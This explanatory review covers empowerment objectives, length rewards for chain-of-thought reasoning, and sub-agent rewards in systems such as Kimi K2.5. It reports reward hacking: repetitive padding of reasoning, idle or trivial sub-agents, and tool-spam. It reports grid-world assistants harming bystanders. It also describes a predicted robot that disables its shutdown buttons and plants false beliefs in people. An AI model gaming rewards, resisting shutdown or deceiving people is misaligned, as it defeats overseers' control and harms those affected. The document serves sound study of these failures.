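Cannell still thinks empowerment is nearly all that a powerful AI needs, provided it empowers people and not itself. The argument relies on instrumental convergence. If most long-term goals require the same early steps, an AI can help people in the long run without a detailed model of human values, by increasing their power to pursue whatever they turn out to value.

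In Cannell's view, an agent that maximises only its own empowerment is dangerous because it is indifferent to people, even though it bears them no ill will. A helpful AI could have almost the same design but differ in whose power it tried to increase. Both would need to predict how the future might go, find themselves and other people in it, and estimate how much power each would have. Both would also start by gaining power for themselves, since a more powerful assistant can help more. Cannell accepts that people may therefore be unable to tell the two apart from what they say or do, and suggests testing them in simulations and inspecting how they work inside.

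The essay also argues that empowerment should be unusually robust to Goodhart's law as a proxy, because the best plans for most goals converge on it as the agent looks further ahead. However, these plans share only their earlier steps. Someone saving for a house and someone who just wants money may follow the same plan for years, until the first buys the house.

In the discussion under the essay, Charlie Steiner raised the problem that an AI that empowers people would have them accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving. One suggested remedy is to make the AI as impatient as people are, and another is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The second is more promising, but it requires some of the value learning that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

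Another commenter doubted that an AI would acquire a robust concept of empowerment just by learning about the world, since the commenter had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. Cannell replied that designers would build the objective in. The commenter also worried that an AI could brainwash someone to be more power-hungry so that they would later gather resources more effectively. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would do better to earn the wealth for them. That may be true, but it would protect people from brainwashing only as long as brainwashing is inefficient.

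They also disagreed about the human values least related to empowerment. Cannell expects these to be the most likely to change anyway. The commenter replied that these values also determine what kind of future we get, so how they change matters a great deal.

### Training assistants to empower people

Cannell describes an early test by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant in a grid world tried to maximise another agent's choices. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved aside to let that agent enter a tunnel with a large reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel and kept the other agent from committing to that route, because a tunnel offers few choices.

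Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method that works in more complex environments. Some of the same researchers then applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), where they trained coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program while someone types. They reasoned that a programmer typing routine code has little influence over the result because the next lines are predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

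To get training examples, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

Eighteen people compared this assistant, in a blind test, with a version of the same model that lacked the extra training and was limited to 20-token suggestions. Fourteen preferred the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. On competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer, the extra training raised the success rate by an average of 192 percent over ordinary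 fine-tuning.

These are good results, but the assistant learned to imitate predictable text rather than to maximise an empowerment score, and the mathematical link to empowerment is a rough upper bound. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of stopping at decisions than about what would happen if an AI pursued human empowerment by any available means. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent, though they don't think their method carries this risk.

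### Useless options and harmed bystanders

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can give them many options they have no use for. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person who might have any of four goals and has three steps to act. The assistant can make all four goals reachable, or it can block them and give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing else.

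With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing on each of three steps. That makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With real help, they can reach one of four goals on any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The assistant chooses the board, even though it gives the person no chance of getting what they want.

This example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no option was useless. They ranked situations by empowerment and by how reliably the person could reach their goals. The two rankings were similar but far from identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

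An assistant can also help one person at another's expense. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The assistant earned reward only for the user's options and didn't know what either person wanted. The two people weren't competing, since both could stand on the goal square at once.

In one layout, the assistant pushed a box that was in the user's way and trapped the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more often as training went on. The researchers tried four reward formulas, including an estimate of empowerment and a simple count of reachable states, and the bystander lost influence under all of them.

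The researchers then made 110 variations of the first layout by moving the key and the goals. The assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96 percent). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway. But all 110 had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the researchers had designed the layout with a bottleneck. We therefore can't infer from this rate how common the problem would be elsewhere.

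One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Across the 106 layouts, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user reached their goal significantly less often than with the original assistant. Yang and colleagues conclude that even an objective that assumes nothing about anyone's goals can look safe with one person and become misaligned when others are present.

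### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham have designed an objective that addresses both problems. They measure a person's power by the goals they could actually reach. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the formula for one person is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where C(s, g) is the discounted probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and they suggest a value of 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or zero. The board of useless switches adds nothing because it doesn't make any goal easier to reach.

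The measure also allows for human error. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible and obey every command at once. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot maximising their measure would limit the number of options and sometimes ask for confirmation. If the person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time and discounts with γ = 0.99, the robot asks for confirmation once. By their formula, asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly.

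The robot combines several people's power by minimising the sum of 2^(−ξI) over everyone, where I is a person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the robot protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving them with 0 bits, their term alone rises to 1, and no gain for the other person can make up for it. The protection can fail with three people who have 1 bit each. The sum starts at 1.5, and the robot can lower it by taking away one person's last choice if this raises each of the others above 2 bits.

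In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the formula in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The grid had only one person in it, so the test doesn't show whether the formula would protect a bystander.

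Their analysis also predicts that a reward based entirely on human power can still lead a robot to protect itself. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either, it will usually disable the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It would leave that button working only if it thought the person was very unlikely to press it. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button as well.

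The robot might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that would help them reach more of their goals. It could even gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all such effects are undesirable, since the robot would produce them only when they increased human power by its own measure. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach. In the later paper on the board of switches, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, don't claim that either empowerment or this measure of human power is a safe objective by itself.

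## Rewarding a language model for longer reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before answering a question. Its length is much easier to measure than empowerment or integrated information, because a program only has to count tokens. In early 2025 many developers wanted their models to write longer chains of thought, and some rewarded length directly.

### Why developers wanted more of it

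A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation on a problem. OpenAI's o1 models made large gains in mathematics and programming by writing long chains of thought, in which they tried several approaches, backtracked when one failed and checked their steps.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero then seemed to show that a model could learn this through reinforcement learning alone. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's responses kept getting longer as it got better at solving problems. Many people took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

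*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gave more direct evidence that long reasoning helps. The researchers trained a model to imitate either long or short worked solutions. The model trained on long solutions passed 70 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and was still improving, while the one trained on short solutions levelled off below 55 percent.

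### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues then studied how reinforcement learning changes the length of reasoning. They first trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on long solutions by a stronger model, keeping only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used 7,500 problems from American high school competitions and a program that compared each answer with the known one.

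At first, each correct answer earned a reward of 1, regardless of the response's length. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens for question and response together. Many responses were then cut off before reaching an answer, and accuracy in training fell, at times to almost zero.

The researchers replaced this with a reward that depends on both correctness and length. If L is the length of the response and M is the maximum length, the reward is

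r = b + ½(a − b)(1 + cos(πL/M))

where a is the reward for an answer of length zero and b is the reward for one that nearly reaches the maximum. The cosine only makes the change from a to b smooth. For correct answers, a was 2 and b was 1. For wrong answers, a was −10 and b was 0. A response that hit the maximum got −10.

| Length as a share of the maximum | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
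| Near zero | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the maximum | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. The aim was for the model to keep thinking about problems it couldn't yet solve and spend little time on the rest. The length and accuracy of Llama's answers became much steadier in training with this reward, and the model did better on the test benchmarks.

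But going from a very short response to a very long one gains 10 points if the answer is wrong and loses only 1 if it is right. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem however long it writes. On average, a very short response earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 10, or −7.6, while one just under the maximum length earns 0.2. Writing more raises the average reward on any problem that the model solves less than 10 times out of 11, even if the extra text does nothing to improve its accuracy.

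Yeo and colleagues also found that the model wrote more when the reward for correct answers was lower relative to the penalty for wrong ones. They call this a kind of trained risk aversion. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one, a very short answer has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than 83 percent of the time. If the reward for a correct answer is 10 and the penalty is unchanged, the model needs to be right only more than half the time.

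### Explosive growth and repetition

In one experiment the researchers reversed the rule for correct answers, so that the reward rose from 0 to 10 with length, while wrong answers earned 0 at any length. The model's answers then grew very rapidly in length. A correct answer at a quarter of the maximum length earned 1.46, and one at three quarters earned 8.54, so the model could gain by tripling its length even if four out of five previously correct answers became wrong. Performance on some benchmarks fell because the model became less able to finish before running out of space.

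The original version of the cosine reward also failed once training went on long enough. The model made its responses to hard problems longer by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic above, since extra text raises the reward most on hard problems, and repetition is the easiest way to add text. When training accuracy was low, the upward pressure on length was stronger and the model repeated itself more.

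The model also explored fewer alternatives even as it wrote more, though such exploration was what had made long reasoning attractive. Yeo and colleagues estimated how often it switched to a new approach by counting the word "alternatively", and the count fell as training continued.

The researchers responded by penalising repetition. A program looks for any run of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the same response, and gives each token in the repeated run a reward of −0.05. The researchers discounted this penalty separately from the reward for the answer, by a factor of 0.99 per token. The total penalty is therefore up to 5 at the start of a long repeated passage, but almost zero 500 tokens earlier, so training discourages the repetition itself more than the reasoning that came before it.

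With the penalty, responses were shorter and the model did better on the benchmarks. The penalty catches only exact repetition, though, so a model could in principle avoid it by rewording the same point. It also didn't prevent the explosive growth, which happened with the penalty switched on.

Counting uses of "alternatively" would be a poor way to reward a model for trying alternatives. When Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward for the answer at 0.99 per token as well, the model used the word more often because it gave up on each approach too quickly. It scored 47.9 percent on MATH-500, compared with 57.8 percent when they left that reward undiscounted and 50.4 percent before any reinforcement learning. They suggest that the steps leading up to a solution received too little credit because most of them came long before the answer.

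A more recent reward for length avoids some of these problems. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets a target length for each problem, equal to the model's original response length plus a fixed increase. A wrong answer loses 0.1 for every 3,000 tokens it falls short of the target. Correct answers lose nothing, and exceeding the target earns nothing more. The penalty is much smaller than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

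The model's accuracy rose, but it met part of the length target by repeating itself. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition and raised average accuracy on five sets of maths problems from 49.4 to 53.8 percent. On three more general benchmarks, the average rose from 66.1 to 67.6 percent. They had considered rewarding the number of different ten-token sequences in a response, but found that this led to reward hacking. Random text would score very high on that measure.

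Developers can run into the same problem when they reward something other than length. In *LongR*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for quoting informative passages from a document. When the reward had no upper limit, the model quoted needlessly wordy or obscure passages.

### Rewarding length by accident

A training algorithm can favour longer responses even when the reward does not depend on length. Liu and colleagues found this in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

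GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. All the tokens in an answer share this advantage, and GRPO averages their contributions to the training objective by dividing by the answer's length.

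Suppose the model writes four answers. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets −0.01 in the shorter answer and −0.001 in the longer one, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens a tenth as strongly. Over time, wrong answers tend to get longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because each token in a short correct answer gets more encouragement.

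This bias came from the step that turns rewards into changes to the model, so nobody could find it by reading the reward, which was just 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

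Yeo and colleagues used OpenRLHF, one of the five programs, so the bias may have contributed to the growth they saw when they rewarded only correct answers, although neither paper tests this.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from the algorithm and called the corrected version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, responses grew much less, wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter, and accuracy was about the same. Length still rose with the reward at first, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth.

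They also questioned whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's famous "aha moments", in which it stopped to reconsider its work, were a sign of reasoning. The model its developers started from already wrote things like "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but the responses that included them were not necessarily more accurate.

Other researchers have since found the same bias. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than a model trained only on correct answers. In a small test on 100 school maths problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212.

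The bias can also favor shorter responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained the same model with GRPO and with a newer algorithm, GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. GSPO also divides by length, but it discards updates that would change the model too much. In practice it discards more of these updates for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates.

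The Meituan group fixed this by multiplying each response's contribution by its length. Responses grew longer again, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding maths competition, was up to 6.9 points higher than with GSPO. But whether GSPO shortens or lengthens responses also depends on the model and the problems. It shortened them when the training set was relatively easy and lengthened them when the researchers added harder maths problems. Wang and colleagues, using a different model, also saw responses grow slowly with GSPO.

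### Token budgets

By 2026, developers were often trying to shorten reasoning, because every token takes time and costs money. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One method, called L1, states a target number of tokens in the prompt and penalises the model for departing from it. Another penalises length more heavily on problems the model usually solves than on hard ones. Answers can also become shorter as a side effect of another reward, as happened when Akbari and colleagues rewarded intrinsic information.

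A length penalty is a growth term with a negative weight, so it can fail in the opposite direction and make a model reason too little. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that models trained with rigid length budgets often couldn't make use of a larger budget later. They cut their reasoning short even when a hard problem needed more and they had space for it. The paper calls this length-overfitting.

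A method called Toggle switches between two rewards every few rounds of training. In one phase, a correct answer is rewarded only if it fits within a token budget. The budget doesn't apply to problems the model gets wrong too often, so training doesn't push the model to give up accuracy on those to save tokens. In the other phase, a correct answer is rewarded at any length up to the model's maximum.

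The developers set a separate budget for each problem once, at the start of training. They have the model answer the problem several times and choose a length between those of its shortest and longest correct answers. Suppose the model solves a problem in six out of eight attempts, and the budget is 8,000 tokens. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens then earns nothing in the first phase and full reward in the second. If the model had solved the problem only once in eight attempts, the 12,000-token answer could earn full reward in both phases.

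Toggle shortened the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25 to 30 percent on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model did much less repeated checking and mechanical calculation. Its output was also shorter on general science questions, even when the developers trained it only on maths and programming.

K2.5 used about 25,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, compared with 30,000 for K2 Thinking, and scored slightly higher. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it used slightly more tokens than K2 Thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of Toggle.

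### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

Several studies from the second half of 2026 examined how much of a model's reasoning is useful. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analyzed 960 responses to AIME problems and found that accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer. Repetition was the best single predictor of failure and more than four times as common in wrong responses as in correct ones. But harder problems lead to longer responses, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

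A better test is to interrupt the same piece of reasoning at different points. Guan, Li and colleagues did this with six models on maths, science and programming problems in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). At each stopping point, they had the model answer 16 times and recorded how often it was right. On average, 64 percent of the reasoning came after the earliest point with the highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points lower than at that point.

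The 9-point figure probably overstates the harm. Guan and colleagues pick the best stopping point after seeing the results, so they sometimes pick one where the model was just lucky. If a model had a 50 percent chance of being right at each of 20 stopping points, and the answers were independent, the best point would show about 73 percent accuracy on average. Accuracy would then seem to fall by 23 points even though the model's chance of being right had stayed the same. Their finding that most later steps leave accuracy unchanged is more reliable, and it suggests that much of the extra length is wasted rather than harmful.

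*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, November 2026) shows how accuracy can fall with reasoning length even if no answer gets worse. Suppose a model is working on four problems and would get three of them right if stopped now. It then finishes two of those three. It has the right answer to only one of the two remaining problems, so accuracy among unfinished problems has dropped from 75 to 50 percent.

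In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished responses fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The responses that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of easier problems from the group lowered the average by 16.8 points. The responses that continued improved on average in every model and setting tested, although the improvement was within the margin of error in the test with the longest limit.

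A model can still lose a correct answer by continuing to reason. Zhou and colleagues took 379 cases where the small model already had the right answer and had it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but in 348 of the cases the model kept the right answer every time. A perfect stopping rule, which knew the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, but it would have saved 39 percent of the tokens.

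The two studies disagree less than it appears from their averages. Both tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, where Guan and colleagues found a loss of 2.8 points and Zhou and colleagues found that perfect stopping would gain 2.5 points on the harder problems. Most of Guan and colleagues' larger average comes from programming and from GPQA, where the same model lost 25.6 points. GPQA is multiple choice, so lucky guesses are more common.

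A designer who rewards length will therefore mostly reward text that doesn't change the answer. But stopping early has risks too. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into a model's reasoning at 90 points where it had the right answer. The model was right 32 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but when allowed to continue, it usually detected the mistake and was right 94 percent of the time.

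## Rewarding a system for creating more agents

A language model can also put more computation into a problem by starting other models to work on parts of it. Some developers have rewarded models for doing so. The best-documented case is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in February 2026.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

K2.5 can act as a main agent with two extra tools. One creates a sub-agent with a name and a role, and the other gives a sub-agent a task. In one demonstration, the Kimi Team gave it 24 hours of computer game video, split into 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The main agent started 32 sub-agents, one for each file, and later nine more to cut clips. Each sub-agent worked separately and sent back only its results, so the main agent didn't have to keep all the video in memory.

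Only the main agent learns in this training. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treats their reports like any other outside information. The Kimi Team froze them because the final outcome is weak evidence of how well any one sub-agent did. A sub-agent can make a mistake that the main agent corrects, or do good work on a task that still ends in a wrong answer.

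If the task outcome is all that counts, the main agent tends to settle into doing everything alone. The Kimi Team call this *serial collapse*. To prevent it, they used a reward with three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the task reward, which scores the final result. The growth term r_parallel rewards the main agent for starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

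The Kimi Team have published neither the reward weights nor an exact formula for r_parallel. Their technical report calls it an instantiation reward, meaning a reward for starting sub-agents. But the May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes it as a reward for real speed-up, and Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page for the next version, lists "true parallelism" among the things rewarded. The difference matters because starting a sub-agent is much easier than saving time with one.

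### A hundred idle sub-agents

The Kimi Team warn of a kind of reward hacking they call *spurious parallelism*, in which the main agent starts many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the work.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can increase an agent's reward. Suppose the main agent gets 1 for solving a task and 0.02 for each sub-agent it starts. It gets 1 if it solves the task alone and 1.2 if it solves it with ten useful sub-agents. If it starts 100 idle sub-agents and submits a wrong answer, it gets 2.

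It would do even better to start the 100 idle sub-agents and then solve the task alone, for a reward of 3, if it had enough steps left. With a smaller weight, the system no longer gains by giving up the task, but it still gains by starting sub-agents it doesn't need. At 0.001 per sub-agent, solving the task earns 1 and starting 100 idle sub-agents earns only 0.1, but doing both still raises the reward to 1.1.

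The survey lists five ways in which teams of language models earn reward without doing the work. One is spurious parallelism, which the survey calls pseudo-parallelism. Another is tool-spam, where a model rewarded for successful tool calls makes many unnecessary ones. Developers have dealt with this by rewarding a tool call only if it contributed to a good final result.

### Rewarding finished subtasks

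The finish-rate term r_finish is meant to make idle sub-agents less attractive. In the example, suppose a finish rate of 100 percent adds 0.9 to the reward. The main agent then gets 2.1 for ten useful sub-agents that all finish their subtasks, and still gets 2 for 100 idle ones. The term also discourages the main agent from assigning subtasks that no sub-agent could complete.

However, the main agent can still choose trivial subtasks. It could ask each of 100 sub-agents to reply "done". All of them would finish, and the reward would be 2.9 even with a wrong answer. Raising λ₂ doesn't help, because the finish rate is the same for trivial subtasks as for useful ones. The honest strategy earns 0.8 less at any value of λ₂.

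Rewarding a finish rate could also make the main agent too cautious. A sub-agent sent to check an unlikely lead may well find nothing. If the program counts that subtask as unfinished, the main agent might learn to assign only subtasks that are likely to succeed.

### Reducing the weights to zero

According to the Kimi Team's announcement, gradually reducing both weights to zero is meant to encourage parallelism early on and then shift the focus to task success.

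In the example, the ten useful sub-agents earn a higher total reward than the 100 trivial ones once λ₁ falls below about 0.011, because 1 + 10λ₁ is then greater than 100λ₁. Lowering this weight discourages both trivial subtasks and idle sub-agents, because it reduces the reward for both. The survey calls such rewards temporary scaffolds.

The training algorithm affects how quickly a reward loses influence as its weight is reduced. Suppose all four of the model's attempts at a problem fail, but two of them each start 100 sub-agents and earn 0.001 per sub-agent. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1. These are the same values as if the last two attempts had solved the problem. So on problems where every attempt has the same outcome, a tiny weight can change the model as much as a large one.

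K2.5's algorithm subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so the four values would be −0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and would shrink with the weight. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which rewards a model for reasoning in parallel threads, also leaves out the division to keep the intended balance between its rewards.

Reducing the bonus's weight doesn't automatically undo what the model has learned. A main agent that had stopped solving tasks altogether would have no task reward to learn from once the bonus was gone. And if idle sub-agents don't lower the task reward, the main agent has no incentive to stop creating them.

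Some experimental evidence supports removing the bonus partway. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trained a small model to write several lines of reasoning side by side and then summarise them, which is similar to delegation but involves no sub-agents. When the reward depended only on accuracy, the model used this structure in 13.6 percent of its answers. Rewarding the structure directly raised that to 80.3 percent but lowered the model's score on AMC 2023, a maths competition, from 69.7 to 59.4 percent.

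They then alternated between two rewards, as the Kimi Team did with token budgets in Toggle. On 80 percent of training steps, the reward depended only on accuracy. On the rest, a correct answer earned 1.2 with parallel reasoning and 1 without it, while a wrong answer earned -1 either way. The model used parallel reasoning in 63 percent of its answers and scored 67.5 percent on AMC 2023.

In a further experiment, they used the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarded accuracy alone. The model used parallel reasoning less and less, but its accuracy on another competition, AIME 2025, kept improving and peaked at 25.6 percent, higher than that of a model trained without parallel reasoning. The bonus had apparently helped the model find better ways to solve problems, some of which it could then use without the parallel structure. But part of the gain may be luck, because 25.6 percent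 was the model's highest score during training and the exam has only 30 questions.

### Counting critical steps

The Kimi Team also changed how they measure the length of an episode. Counting every step by every agent would make delegation look no faster than working alone. They count *critical steps* instead, which are roughly the steps someone waiting for the answer would have to sit through:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest sub-agent in stage t)

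Suppose the task is to read 12 documents and write a summary. Reading each document takes ten steps, writing the summary takes one, and starting any number of sub-agents at once takes one.

| How the main agent organises the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything itself | 121 | 121 |
| Four sub-agents with three documents each | 32 | 122 |
| Four sub-agents, one with nine documents and three with one each | 92 | 122 |
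| Twelve sub-agents with one document each | 12 | 122 |
| The same twelve, and 88 more that take one trivial step each | 12 | 210 |

If the limit is 40 critical steps, the main agent can't finish alone or with the unbalanced team. It has to divide the work sensibly to get the task reward, so it still has a reason to delegate after both weights reach zero. The Kimi Team strengthened this incentive by training on tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't tell the main agent to use sub-agents.

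The measure neither rewards nor penalises the 88 trivial sub-agents. Any sub-agent that finishes before the slowest one incurs no penalty, even though its computation costs money. *E³-Orch* (2026) addresses this in a similar system by training the main agent to minimise the cost of carrying out its plan as well as to do the task well.

Total steps divided by critical steps is a measure of speed-up, but it would be a poor reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* warns that redundant sub-agents can inflate this ratio. In the example, the ratio is about 10 with twelve useful sub-agents. If 24 sub-agents read every document twice, it rises to about 20, although the answer arrives no sooner. To be safer than a growth term that counts sub-agents, one that rewards speed-up must compare the team's time with the time a single agent would actually have needed.

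### What the training achieved

On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, K2.5's item-level F1 score rose from 72.8 percent when it worked alone to 79.0 percent with sub-agents. F1 combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. With sub-agents, K2.5 also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than it did alone. The speedup was largest for the highest target, an F1 of 70 percent.

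The gain was larger on BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, where accuracy rose from 60.6 to 78.4 percent. Much of this gain seems to come from working around memory limits, since a single K2.5 agent that cleared its history whenever it ran out of space scored 74.9 percent, 3.5 points below the team. The team could also do more work in total, because each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps.

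These results compare K2.5 with and without sub-agents, not training with and without the growth term. The Kimi Team report that both accuracy and parallelism rose during training. If parallelism kept rising after the reward weights had become small, the task reward must have been sustaining the increase, but the team haven't published the schedule for reducing the weights. They have continued to use the method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page describes a later version with up to 300 sub-agents.

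Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar reward directly in *The Era of Agentic Organization*. They trained a model to act as an organiser that can hand questions to other copies of itself. The part of the reward for growth was the average share of the available agents at work, capped at a set threshold. They capped it because keeping many agents busy is usually easier than finding the right answer.

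On maths problems with up to four agents, an average of 45 percent of the agents were working with the term and 26 percent without it. One agent is 25 percent of four, so the model without the term was working almost entirely alone, much as expected under serial collapse. The term also raised accuracy on AMC 2023 from 71.3 to 73.3 percent and cut the time to an answer by about a quarter. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 85.3 to 89.0 percent.

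The same study also rewarded the organiser for starting new work after it had merged earlier results, to encourage it to build on them. This reward made training unstable, and the model sometimes ended up starting one agent at a time and waiting for each to finish.

*ThreadWeaver* gives its bonus for parallel speed only when the answer is correct, and caps the bonus at a small fraction of the reward for correctness. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a yes-or-no reward for whether the number of calls the main model makes in a round meets a threshold, so further calls earn nothing more.

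### Do more sub-agents help?

Even real parallel work doesn't always save much time. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as main agents on 400 tasks in *SwarmBench*. They measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and the time saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attributed the difference to how well the main agent avoided waiting and repeated work.

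K2.5 also came ninth of the ten in average accuracy, with 32.8 percent against 50.5 percent for GPT-5.4. The test doesn't establish that a habit left over from its reward for starting sub-agents caused the low score, because Gao and colleagues didn't let the main agents use tools and supplied different sub-agents from the ones K2.5 had trained with. Another model, Qwen3.5, also ran many sub-agents at once but scored 40.6 percent.

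Higher spending didn't reliably improve the results either. Accuracy generally rose with cost on maths problems and file downloads. On most of the other tasks, some of the cheaper runs did almost as well as the best.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied tasks in which an agent has to build a whole program. The main agent could start up to 20 sub-agents at once and decided how many to use. On randomly chosen tasks, using sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

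The gain was larger on hard tasks, though part of it had little to do with the number of agents. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47 percent of the hidden tests, while a team reached 77 percent. The single agent had mainly been stopping too early, since it reached 75 percent when the researchers added one sentence telling it to explore the original program first. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, passed 88 percent alone, and sub-agents added only 2 points.

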